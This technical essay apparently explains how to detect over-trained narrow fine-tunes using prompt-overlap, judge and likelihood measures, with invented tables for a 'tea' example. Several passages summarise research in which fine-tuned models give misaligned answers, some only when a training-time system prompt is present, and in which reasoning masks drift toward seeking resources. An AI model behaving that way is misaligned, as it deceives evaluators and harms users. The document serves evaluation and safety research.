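In *WIKIQA*, Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) paired 3,047 questions from the search engine Bing with sentences from Wikipedia, 1,473 of which human workers marked as correct answers. Of these answers, 20.3% shared no content words with the question. For example, one correct answer to "How did Seminole war end?" is that the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule. The rate should be lower for chat replies, because a single sentence from an encyclopedia article often relies on the title or earlier sentences to name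 the subject.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the candidate sentences by how many of the question's content words each contained. On a scale where 1 means the correct sentence always came first, this scored 0.49 on the new dataset and 0.67 on an older one whose creators had chosen only sentences that shared words with the question. A neural network that compared whole sentences scored 0.63 on the new dataset, and 0.67 when combined with word counts. Word matching was therefore a weak test by itself, but it added information that the network lacked.

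*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written documents, shows that documents can lose most of their topic words but much less of their subject matter. The writing models were told to develop each subject without using the topic words as labels, which cut the leakage of those words from 82.2% to 4.4% for one model and from 61.5% to 23.1% for another. A judge that didn't know which instructions had produced each document found that coverage of the assigned topics fell by only 11.7 points, with an interval from 3.4 to 19.5. For this reason, *SHELF* doesn't measure coverage by similarity to the topic's wording.

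A developer can reduce these errors by accepting related words, such as "bike" for "bicycle". Louis and Higgins tried this with the short essay prompts, giving the original words 20 times the weight of the added ones. For learners of English, adding inflected forms such as "friendlier" for "friendly" cut false alarms from 9.7% to 6.3%. Correcting the essays' spelling cut them to 5.4%, but the share of off-topic essays that the method missed rose from 11.1% to 12.7%. For advanced writers, adding synonyms halved false alarms from 2.9% to 1.4% and slightly increased misses. The added words also have to suit the prompt. For example, "level" can be a synonym for "flat", but not in a prompt about a flat tyre.

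The score usually drops to 0 when the prompt and response are in different languages. If a user asks a question in Korean and the model answers in English, the two texts may share nothing but names, even if the answer is correct. Requests to translate a phrase have the same problem and don't belong in the test.

Short answers can also score 0. One prompt in Chen and colleagues' examples asks who is considered the bachelor president of the United States. The correct answer, "James Buchanan", contains none of the prompt's five content words. A fine-tuned Pythia model generated "the president of the United States is the president", which contains three of them and scores 0.60.

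### Bad answers with high scores

If the over-trained tea model opened with "You asked how to fix a flat bicycle tyre," its reply would score 1.00, higher than the intended reply. In a similar example from Chen and colleagues, a pretrained-only Pythia model was asked for a table of average December temperatures by state. It restated the instructions and then repeated the user's request, including the misspelling "Ameria". The part of the reply that they print contains every content word of the prompt but no temperatures.

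A simple way to find copied questions is to look for four-word sequences that appear in both the prompt and the reply. The tea model's opening shares "fix a flat bicycle" and "a flat bicycle tyre" with the prompt. If the developer deletes any sentence containing such a match before counting, the reply scores 0. But the same rule would delete the first sentence of a helpful reply that begins, "To fix a flat bicycle tyre, take off the wheel." It is safer to compute the score with and without the deletion and read the replies whose scores differ.

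*Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after users tell them not to, used a four-word detector to look for near-verbatim repetition of the question. The study first removed the answer options and general instructions from each prompt so that only the question could match. Such repetition was rare across 477,240 outputs from six models on six datasets. A narrow fine-tune could still teach a model to restate every question, so a developer should check for it instead of relying on this result.

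Some misses are harder to find. An over-trained model might write, "Fix yourself a cup of tea, and the flat tyre on your bicycle will seem less of a nuisance." This reply contains all four of the prompt's content words and copies no four-word sequence from it, so it passes both checks without helping the user. The reply still depends on the prompt, but the model performs the trained behaviour instead of answering.

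Content-word overlap also ignores word order. If someone asks how to stop a dog chasing a cat, a reply about stopping a cat chasing a dog scores 1.00. Broder notes that resemblance has the same problem when it compares single words, because two texts can score perfectly when one just rearranges the other's words. Comparing longer sequences makes the measure more sensitive to order, but for chat replies it would mostly reward copying.

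A model that ignores only part of the prompt can also keep a moderate score. If it answers every question about bicycle tyres with the same general remarks, it can score 0.50 on "fix, flat, bicycle, tyre" by using the last two words. The developer could check "fix" and "flat" separately, since they specify the request, but a good answer is also most likely to paraphrase those words.

### Studies that come close

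No published study appears to use content-word overlap with the prompt to track over-training in a narrow fine-tune. The closest work on the effect of longer training is *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019), which compared chatbots at the point of lowest validation loss and after 150 epochs, when they had overfitted. The overfitted chatbots' replies were no further from the reference replies in shared word sequences or meaning, but they were occasionally too specific and irrelevant. These measures do not directly test whether replies reuse the prompt's words, and the study left human evaluation for future work.

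In *your model organisms might be fried*, researchers at Arcadia Alignment looked for the opposite sign, training content that the prompt did not call for. They tested *AuditBench* models that had trained on documents about a fictional AI model and laboratory. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned one of the two names. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were complete non-sequiturs, since the prompt had nothing to do with AI, technology or the model's own identity. That suggests that about 6% of all completions brought up the training content in response to an unrelated prompt. A developer who suspects over-training could use both a search for such names and content-word overlap, because the search would not show whether the model had also answered the question, and overlap would not reveal a leak that came after a full answer.

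The prompt's words are the basis of the measure that Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used to study censorship. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics in China. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so they split it with a program called Jieba. They then computed

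$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}}.$$

For 72 topics (about 11%), the reasoning contained at least one topic word and the answer contained none. This happened for none of the 20 non-sensitive topics that Qiu and colleagues used for comparison. They describe such answers as off-topic, but an answer that discusses the topic in other words could get the same score.

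Dividing by the words in the reasoning helps show whether a model took up the topic but left it out of the answer. This would work less well for over-training, which may affect the reasoning too. If a fine-tuned model's reasoning were also about tea, the denominator would be zero and the score undefined. The number of content words in the prompt is a safer denominator, because training cannot change it.

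## Comparing the overlap with the base model

A content-word overlap of 0.42 means little by itself. If the model scored 0.50 before fine-tuning, it still repeats most of the prompt words it used to repeat, but if it scored 0.90, it now repeats fewer than half. The score also depends on the prompts and the length of the replies, so a developer needs the same measurement on the base model and an estimate of how much overlap arises by chance.

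### What the base-model control holds fixed

The control shows the effect of the fine-tune only if nothing else differs between the two measurements, so both models need the same prompts and the same text around them. That surrounding text can come from the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single text a model processes, with markers for where each turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5 models have a default system prompt, while Qwen3 ships without one. The most reliable check is to print the complete text that each model receives and compare the two.

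Qwen3's template also has a switch that turns off the model's written reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. Reasoning can make much of a fine-tune's effect hard to detect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. The model then answered unrelated questions about whether it would seek more resources or influence than its task required. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, it gave about 1 percentage point fewer aligned answers with reasoning on and 30 points fewer with reasoning off.

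Kaplan measured the model's values, but reasoning might also hide a loss of prompt dependence, so it makes sense to test both models with and without reasoning. Only the final answer should count towards the overlap, because the reasoning may restate the question. In another test, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers were then about the trip. Text before the answer can therefore make a model answer off-topic without any further training.

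Sampling settings can change the overlap directly. The manual for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a repetition penalty that makes a token less likely if it has already appeared in the prompt or the reply. Qwen's example code for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sets this penalty to 1.05, the model's default. Even this small penalty can have a noticeable effect, because the usual implementation divides a token's raw score by the penalty if the score is positive. A score of 20 becomes about 19, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about 2.6.

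The two models can easily end up with different penalties. According to Qwen's documentation, vLLM takes its sampling settings from a configuration file stored with the model. If the developer saves the fine-tuned copy without this file, it may run with no penalty while the base model runs with one. The fine-tuned model would then repeat the prompt's words more freely, which could hide a real loss. Passing every setting explicitly avoids this. The maximum reply length needs particular care because the default in vLLM's own list of settings is 16 tokens, far too few for most answers.

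Replies with the same maximum length can still differ in actual length, which has a large effect on how many words they share. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared pairs of people with pairs of AI agents in games where partners have to agree on which object they are describing. The agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn and the people about 7, and this difference accounted for the agents' nearly six-fold excess in shared expressions. A developer who cuts replies to a common length should report the overlap before and after cutting.

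Reasoning models can also run out of tokens before they answer. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen almost never did, but the version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions. An empty answer shares no words with the prompt, so it scores 0 even if the model was working on the right question. The number of empty answers is worth reporting separately. Discarding empty answers and asking again can bias the result, and Kaplan suspects that this hid part of the change in the fine-tuned models.

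### Measuring overlap by chance

The over-trained tea model's speech contains the words "warm" and "pot". If a user asks, "How do I keep a pot plant warm in winter?", the speech contains two of the five content words and scores 0.40, although the model would have given the same speech to anyone. To measure such accidents, the developer compares each reply with the prompts it did not answer. For $n$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and their replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the shuffled overlap is

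$$S = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i} O(x_i, y_j).$$

Suppose the test has five prompts. The speech scores 0.40 on the one about the pot plant and 0 on the other four, because it shares no words with them. If the model gives the speech every time, its average overlap is 0.08. The shuffled overlap is also 0.08, because swapping identical replies changes nothing.

Researchers who study conversation use the same kind of control. *Analysing Cross-Speaker Convergence in Face-to-Face Dialogue* (2024) examined how speakers come to share expressions when they describe objects to each other. Two people may use the same words just because they are describing the same object, so the researchers built 66 artificial dialogues from the speech of people who had never talked to each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, such artificial pairs shared only 14 expressions, and 13 of the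 21 pairs shared none, so the researchers could attribute most of the real pairs' shared wording to their interaction.

The artificial dialogues in the 2024 study kept the speakers' roles and matched speech about the same object. A developer can similarly shuffle replies among prompts on the same topic, pairing a reply about fixing a tyre with a prompt about choosing one. If replies overlap no more with their own prompts than with the others on that topic, the model may be responding to the topic and ignoring the request.

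Each checkpoint needs its own value of $S$. A model that starts to write long replies full of common words will match more prompts by accident, and subtracting the base model's $S$ would count the extra matches as evidence that it used the prompt. For a terse model, whose chance overlap may be close to zero, subtracting the base model's $S$ would remove too much.

### Retained overlap

Subtracting the chance overlap from each model's score and dividing one result by the other gives the retained overlap:

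$$R = \frac{O_{\text{ft}} - S_{\text{ft}}}{O_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{base}}},$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning changes nothing, $R$ is 1 apart from sampling noise. It can exceed 1 if the fine-tuned model repeats more of the prompt's words than the base model did, for example because it has learned to restate each question.

If a model completely ignores its prompts, $R$ is zero on average. The reply to prompt $i$ then has the same distribution as the reply to any other prompt $j$, so

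$$\mathbb{E}\,O(x_i, y_i) = \mathbb{E}\,O(x_i, y_j).$$

The shuffled overlap pairs every prompt with $n-1$ replies, so all prompts count equally in $S$, as they do in $O$. If the fine-tuned model ignores the prompt, the two overlaps therefore have the same average over the prompts, $\mathbb{E}\,O_{\text{ft}} = \mathbb{E}\,S_{\text{ft}}$. The numerator of $R$ is then zero on average, though it may be slightly above or below zero in any one test. An $R$ of zero does not prove that the model ignores the prompt, because a model that answers every question entirely in synonyms could also have an $R$ of zero.

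Values between 0 and 1 have a simple meaning if the model sometimes gives a stock reply and otherwise answers as the base model did. Let $q$ be the share of stock replies and $c$ the average overlap between the stock reply and the prompts. Then, on average,

$$O_{\text{ft}} = (1-q)\,O_{\text{base}} + qc, \qquad S_{\text{ft}} = (1-q)\,S_{\text{base}} + qc.$$

The $qc$ term cancels in the subtraction, leaving $R = 1 - q$. In this case, retained overlap equals $G$, the model's prompt dependence relative to the base model, if the stock reply is not also a real answer to one of the prompts. In general, the two can differ because $G$ is not based on shared words.

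### Reading the checkpoints of a run

Suppose the tea developer tests the base model and three checkpoints. The numbers are invented, and the behaviour rate is the share of replies that recommend tea.

| Checkpoint | Behaviour rate | Overlap $O$ | Shuffled overlap $S$ | Retained overlap $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Step 100 | 15% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Step 300 | 85% | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
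| Step 1000 | 99% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A developer who looked only at the behaviour rate would choose step 1000. By then the overlap above chance has dropped from 0.42 to 0.02, so the model has almost stopped using its prompts. Without the shuffled control, the developer would compare the raw overlaps, 0.10 and 0.50, and conclude that a fifth of the overlap remained.

The behaviour rate and the retained overlap can each be acceptable or too low.

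| | High retained overlap | Low retained overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Low behaviour rate** | Under-trained | Damaged without learning |
| **High behaviour rate** | As intended | Over-trained |

Step 100 is under-trained, step 300 is as intended, and step 1000 is over-trained. A model can also be damaged without learning the behaviour. None of these checkpoints is, but a learning rate that is far too high could cause this, producing garbled replies that mention neither tea nor tyres. More training helps only an under-trained model. A damaged model also has a low behaviour rate, so a developer who ignored its retained overlap might train it further and make it worse.

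The model might have stopped answering at any point between steps 300 and 1000, so the developer should repeat that part of the run with more frequent checkpoints before deciding how much longer it is safe to train.

A retained overlap of 0.83 at step 300 could mean that 17% of the replies are stock speeches about tea, or that every reply answers its question but repeats fewer of the question's words. The scores for individual prompts help to distinguish these cases. Stock speeches would form a cluster near zero, while a general change of wording would lower most scores a little. It also helps to check that the same replies both recommend tea and answer the question.

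### Several replies per prompt

With random sampling, a model's replies and score vary from one test to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can give scores further apart than those published for two rival models. A developer can measure this variation by testing the base model twice and computing $R$ from the two sets of replies, and $R$ should be close to 1. Kaplan ran a similar check on 40 versions of two models, and the 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of them, about as often as expected by chance.

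Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from sampling. With $n$ prompts and $K$ replies to each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{O}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompts}} + \frac{V_{\text{sampling}}}{K}\right).$$

Here $V_{\text{prompts}}$ is the variance of the true mean scores of different prompts, and $V_{\text{sampling}}$ is the average variance among replies to the same prompt. Extra replies reduce only the contribution of $V_{\text{sampling}}$. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the chance of a right answer is uniform between 0 and 1. Using two replies per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using six cuts it by five-ninths. No number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds. If new prompts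 are easy to write, adding them is usually a better use of computing time than generating more replies to the old ones.

Lowering the temperature to zero also removes the sampling noise, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In a similar example, a question the model answered correctly 60% of the time is now answered correctly every time, while one it answered correctly 40% of the time is now always answered wrongly. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average score, so the developer would get a precise score for a model that behaves differently from the one people will use.

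### Paired differences and the bootstrap

Some prompts produce high overlap in almost any good answer and others produce little, so the scores of the two models tend to rise and fall together. Subtracting the scores prompt by prompt removes much of this shared variation. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the average difference has a standard error of

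$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

In the invented run, the overlap fell by 0.08 between the base model and step 300. Suppose $\sigma = 0.3$, $\rho = 0.5$ and there are 100 prompts with one reply each. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.042 and a 95% interval from about 0.00 to 0.16, which just includes zero. The paired standard error is 0.030, and the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.14. Pairing halves the variance without extra replies. (Miller's worked example with the same correlation gives a reduction of a third, but Miller's formula gives a half.) Averaging over many replies per prompt can reduce the standard error much further. For a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that it cuts the paired standard error to between a quarter and a half of its size.

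Retained overlap is a ratio built from four averages, and each reply enters the shuffled overlap many times, so this formula does not apply to it directly. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but useful for complicated estimates, and $R$ is one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the test set with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
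2. For each drawn prompt, take all its replies from both models.
3. Recompute $O$ and $S$ for each model, and then $R$.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values of $R$.

If a prompt appears twice in a draw, the shuffled overlap must not pair a reply with the other copy of its own prompt. Such a pair is a real match, and counting it as a chance match would make $S$ slightly too high.

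Variants of the same prompt should be resampled together. Sixty prompts that ask about ten subjects in six ways each are closer to ten independent observations than to sixty. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and resampled whole questions, because the similarity between answers to paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

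The 95% interval for $R$ at step 300 is roughly 0.70 to 0.96, under the same assumptions as before and ignoring noise in $S$. At step 1000, the upper end would be below 0.2. One hundred prompts are therefore enough to recognise a model that has almost stopped answering, but not to distinguish a small loss from a moderate one.

All these intervals describe one trained model. Retraining with another random seed will give a different result, and testing the first model on more prompts can't show how different. Kaplan found that two fine-tunes on the same data agreed within their intervals, but readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. It is therefore best to run both models on the same server in the same session.

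### Fixing the thresholds in advance

Whether a checkpoint counts as "under-trained" or "over-trained" depends on the thresholds the developer chooses. A developer who chooses them after seeing the table can easily pick a minimum that a favourite checkpoint happens to meet. Suppose the developer decides beforehand that an acceptable model must recommend tea in at least 80% of replies and have a retained overlap of at least 0.70.

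A checkpoint should pass only if the lower ends of both intervals clear their minimums. With 100 prompts, the interval for retained overlap at step 300 barely clears its minimum, but the interval for the behaviour rate, 78% to 92%, starts too low. With 200 prompts and the same averages, the intervals would be about 0.74 to 0.93 for retained overlap and 80% to 90% for the behaviour rate, and the checkpoint would just pass. If the developer had required a retained overlap of 0.80, the test would need about 1,500 prompts with one reply each, because the measured value is so close to that minimum.

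A test with ten prompts would find almost no difference from the base model statistically significant, so an insignificant result is not enough on its own. Kaplan calculates the smallest true change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The test with 100 prompts has a paired standard error of 0.030, which makes this change 0.084, so it would miss a real drop of 0.08 in overlap about one time in four. When Kaplan's own tests found no change, the paper reported how large a change they could have missed and compared it with a limit of 5 percentage points. Kaplan acknowledges that this limit was used in planning but not formally fixed before the measurements, which makes it a weaker standard.

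### Behaviours that change the wording

Some trained behaviours lower the overlap without making the replies less relevant. A model trained to be terse might answer the question about the tyre with "Patch the inner tube," which is sensible advice but has an overlap of 0. The base model is then a poor standard for comparison, because its replies can be longer and repeat more of the question's words.

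A second control can separate the trained behaviour from other effects of the training data. The developer fine-tunes another copy of the base model with the same prompts, number of steps and learning rate. The responses lack the behaviour but match the originals in length, language and tone. Kaplan needed such a dataset for a fine-tune on risky financial advice, but the researchers who released the risky answers had not released a safe set. Kaplan therefore had another language model write prudent answers to the same 6,000 questions, matching the risky ones in length and tone.

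Suppose all the tea developer's training responses were very short, and the matched fine-tune was trained on equally short responses that didn't mention tea. The numbers are again invented.

| Model | Overlap $O$ | Shuffled overlap $S$ | Overlap above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Short replies without tea | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Short replies with tea | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

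The tea model's retained overlap is 0.52 relative to the base model, so it appears to have lost nearly half of its prompt dependence. But its retained overlap is 0.92 relative to the matched fine-tune, so most of the drop came from something the two fine-tunes share, probably their short replies.

The secure-code versions in studies of emergent misalignment serve the same purpose. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and by 31 for Qwen3.5 with reasoning off. If the only comparison had been with the unmodified models, Kaplan might have blamed the harmful advice for changes that any fine-tuning on medical questions would have caused.

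However, comparison with the matched fine-tune cannot replace comparison with the base model. If both fine-tunes trained for 1,000 steps on a few dozen examples and both stopped answering, their retained overlaps would both be close to zero, and the ratio between them could still be close to 1, or almost any other value. The developer therefore needs to report both comparisons and check that the matched model's retained overlap is not close to zero.

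If terseness is the trained behaviour, a matched fine-tune without it would write long replies, so the problem would remain. The developer can instead tell the base model to answer in at most ten words and use those replies for the comparison. This works for any behaviour the base model can show on request.

Replies in another language need a different solution. If a model learns to answer English questions in Korean, its overlap and its shuffled overlap both drop to almost zero, whether it answers well or not. The base model's overlaps would also be almost zero if it were told to answer in Korean, so the ratio would again be unstable. Translating both models' replies into the language of the prompts before counting makes the comparison possible again, as long as the same translator is used for both.

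### A control in the wrong condition

A control can fail because of a line of text that nobody chose to include. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides background to one such case. It studied three ways of preventing or reducing emergent misalignment, including further fine-tuning on harmless data. All three could appear to work in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the original training.

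A researcher who tried to reproduce this result used LoRA to fine-tune two models on the same 10,000 harmless conversations. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had already learned to give bad medical advice. The other was the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which served as a control for the effect of the harmless data. In the first tests, the control gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time, compared with 3.28% for the model that had learned to give bad advice.

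The chat template explained this. If the user supplies no system prompt, Qwen2.5's template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The researcher had supplied none, so this text was in all 10,000 training examples. It was also in the test that the researcher regarded as the neutral baseline. The fine-tuned control had become sensitive to the text, so this test was triggering the effect.

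The researcher then ran 26 questions with and without the sentence that names Qwen and Alibaba Cloud, and repeated the fine-tune with two more random seeds. A language model judged the answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers with the sentence | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first seed | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Fine-tuned, second seed | 5.20% | 1.05% |
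| Fine-tuned, third seed | 5.36% | 1.68% |

The effect appeared with all three seeds, but it was small, and the researcher had written 18 of the 26 questions. For the first seed, 17% of answers were too incoherent to count when the sentence was present, compared with 3% when it was absent. Including these answers reduced the effect from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7.

The same mistake could spoil a test of retained overlap, although the researcher measured misalignment rather than whether the answers addressed the questions. Suppose the tea developer fine-tunes a Qwen2.5 model without setting a system prompt, so the default one is included with every speech about Assam. The model might then praise tea whenever the default prompt is present and answer normally when the developer tests it with a different one. The checkpoint would look under-trained, with a low behaviour rate and a retained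 overlap near 1, but users who didn't set a system prompt would get only answers about tea. If the developer responded by training the model further, the problem would get worse.

The base model would give no warning, since the sentence had no effect on misalignment before fine-tuning. The developer can catch the problem by testing both models with the exact system prompt from training, with the one planned for actual use, and with none. The last test needs care, because the template inserted its default when the field was left blank. This test is easier with Qwen3 and later models, which have no default system message according to Qwen's documentation. But moving the same script from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 silently changes the text that the model receives.

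## Other ways to measure whether the prompt still matters

Retained overlap can be low when a model answers the question in synonyms, and high when it repeats the question and then ignores it. A developer who gets a surprising value therefore needs a second measure that does not count shared words, and needs to run it on the base model too.

### Asking a judge for a rating

The most direct method is to give each prompt and its reply to another language model, the judge, and ask for a rating. The result depends heavily on what the judge is asked to rate.

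Studies of emergent misalignment usually ask whether a reply is coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, had GPT-4o rate the replies for coherence from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as coherent. Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen models gave coherent replies more than 99% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier Qwen-Coder-32B model fine-tuned on insecure code. The earlier model often answered unrelated questions with code, so the new models may also have been better at answering the question asked.

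A coherence score is less certain to catch a fluent reply to the wrong question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) prints a prompt for a judge that rates coherence "in the context of the question", where a score of 100 means the model clearly understood the question. A strict judge should mark down a speech about Assam given in reply to a question about a tyre. But the prompt also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it is coherent. A judge might give the speech 60, which would be a pass, for being clear and well written.

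The developer can test the judge by giving it the base model's replies paired with questions they did not answer, which makes them fluent but off-topic. If many of these pairs score above 50, the judge can't detect a model that ignores its prompt. If they score low, their average can serve as the chance level, as the shuffled overlap does for word counts.

Turner and colleagues also checked whether replies kept returning to the training subject. Four more judges rated how much each reply referred to medicine, finance, sport or code. The extreme-sports model mentioned sport more than before, but 90% of its misaligned replies were not about sport. The model trained on financial advice mentioned finance less than the model trained on code did, and some of the questions, such as how to make a quick buck, invited talk of money. So these models were probably not giving the same reply to every question.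 But the topic ratings don't show that the models answered the question, because a reply about neither sport nor the question would also get a low rating for sport.

A misalignment measure that counts only coherent replies can hide a loss of coherence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice and tested every 25th checkpoint. They counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Under this rule, a checkpoint that starts producing incoherent replies can appear better aligned, so the share of coherent replies should be reported in its own column.

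### Scoring the behaviour and the answer separately

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it follows ordinary instructions. Their judge gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2: $c$ for how well it included the concept, $i$ for how well it related to the instruction, and $f$ for fluency. They combined the scores with the harmonic mean,

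$$M = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. With tea as the concept, a good judge should score the three invented replies about the flat tyre as follows.

| State of the model | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| As intended | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Over-trained | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The harmonic mean is low for both faulty models, as it should be, but it doesn't show which one needs more training and which needs less. The developer has to look at the concept and instruction scores separately to find that out.

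The order in which the scores are combined and averaged also matters. Suppose half of a model's replies praise tea without answering, and the other half answer without mentioning tea. The average scores are 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though no reply did what the developer wanted. Taking the harmonic mean for each reply first, then averaging across replies, gives 0. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses this order for its instruction and fluency scores, so a zero on either makes the combined score for that reply zero.

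A judge that gives all three scores at once may let one influence another, for example by marking down the fluency of an irrelevant reply. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by calling the judge separately for each score, which triples the number of calls.

*AxBench* included some narrow fine-tunes. For each concept, Wu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on 72 responses that worked the concept into an answer. These models had an average harmonic mean of 0.62 out of 2, while the same models without fine-tuning scored 0.89 when a prompt told them to use the concept. We can't tell from the combined figures which of the three scores caused the difference.

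Wu and colleagues did separate the instruction score from the concept score when they steered models by adding a vector to the activations. The instruction score fell steadily as they increased the steering strength, whatever method had produced the vector. In earlier layers, the concept score rose at first and then fell too, so with strong enough steering the model lost both the answer and the behaviour. Over-training might follow the same course, but the researchers set the strength directly rather than increasing it through more training.

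The judges are far from exact. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which uses the same scoring scheme, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 replies. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge and the people, and 0.57 among the people. The judge was therefore about as good as another human rater, but any single rating is noisy. Averaging over many prompts reduces random errors but not a consistent tendency to be lenient with off-topic replies, so the test with mismatched pairs is worth running here too.

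### Comparing likelihoods

The fine-tuned model's own probabilities can show whether the prompt matters, with no judge involved. For a reply $y$ to prompt $x$ and an unrelated prompt $x'$, the developer computes

$$d = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y \mid x').$$

If the prompt has no effect, the reply is equally likely after the correct prompt and the unrelated one, so $d$ is 0. Each additional bit of $d$ doubles the ratio of the reply's probability after the correct prompt to its probability after the unrelated one.

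The choice of reply matters a great deal. Suppose that 99% of the time the over-trained tea model gives one of about 4,000 equally likely speeches about tea, and that otherwise it replies as the base model would. Here $x$ is the question about the tyre and $x'$ is a question about a tax return.

| Model | Reply being scored | $\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ | $\log_2 p(y \mid x')$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
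| Base model | Its own repair advice | −60 | −95 | 35 bits |
| Over-trained | Its own speech about tea | −12 | −12 | 0 bits |
| Over-trained | The base model's repair advice | −66.6 | −101.6 | 35 bits |

Fine-tuning has made the repair advice 100 times less likely after either question, so both log-probabilities fall by 6.6 and the difference between them stays the same. A developer who scored only a fixed set of good answers would conclude nothing was wrong. The measure works only if the developer scores each model on its own replies.

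This happened with Hewitt and colleagues' pretrained-only Llama model. It usually gave the correct response a higher probability than a response to another instruction, but the replies it wrote itself almost never won a comparison. Fixed answers are still useful for checking whether the model can use the prompt at all. If $d$ is still high for good fixed answers but close to 0 for the model's own replies, the model can probably still use the prompt but no longer does so when it writes its own replies.

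Likelihoods can also provide an estimate of mutual information. Instead of one unrelated prompt, the developer uses the average over all $n$ test prompts:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_j)}.$$

The estimate cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, or 6.6 bits for 100 prompts, so a few extreme replies can't dominate it as they can an average of $d$. But it requires scoring every reply after every prompt, so 100 prompts take 10,000 calculations instead of 200.

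An earlier score of this type compares a response's loss with and without its instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, call it instruction-following difficulty:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. A low value means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A value above 1 means that it provides no useful context, and Li and colleagues treat such pairs as mismatched. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) likewise discards every example that scores 1 or more when it selects training data for writing code that describes electronic circuits.

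Li and colleagues also designed the score to select training data, not to test models. They preferred examples with high scores below 1, and a model trained on about 5% of Alpaca, a dataset of tens of thousands of varied instructions, beat one trained on all of it. When three people compared the two models on 100 instructions, the model trained on the smaller selection won 49 times and lost 26. In a narrow dataset, the same rule could favour the wrong examples, because interchangeable speeches about tea would score close to 1.

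An unrelated prompt is a better comparison than no prompt for tracking a fine-tune. The tea model may assign its speech a higher probability after any question than after none, because it learned to give the speech in reply to questions. Its IFD would then be below 1 even if the content of the question made no difference.

A ratio of losses is also misleading when a model is nearly certain of the response. The IFD is 0.5 whether the instruction lowers the loss from 2 to 1 or from 0.02 to 0.01, although the instruction hardly helps in the second case. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a ratio of perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this ratio depends on the difference between the losses and is 0.37 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

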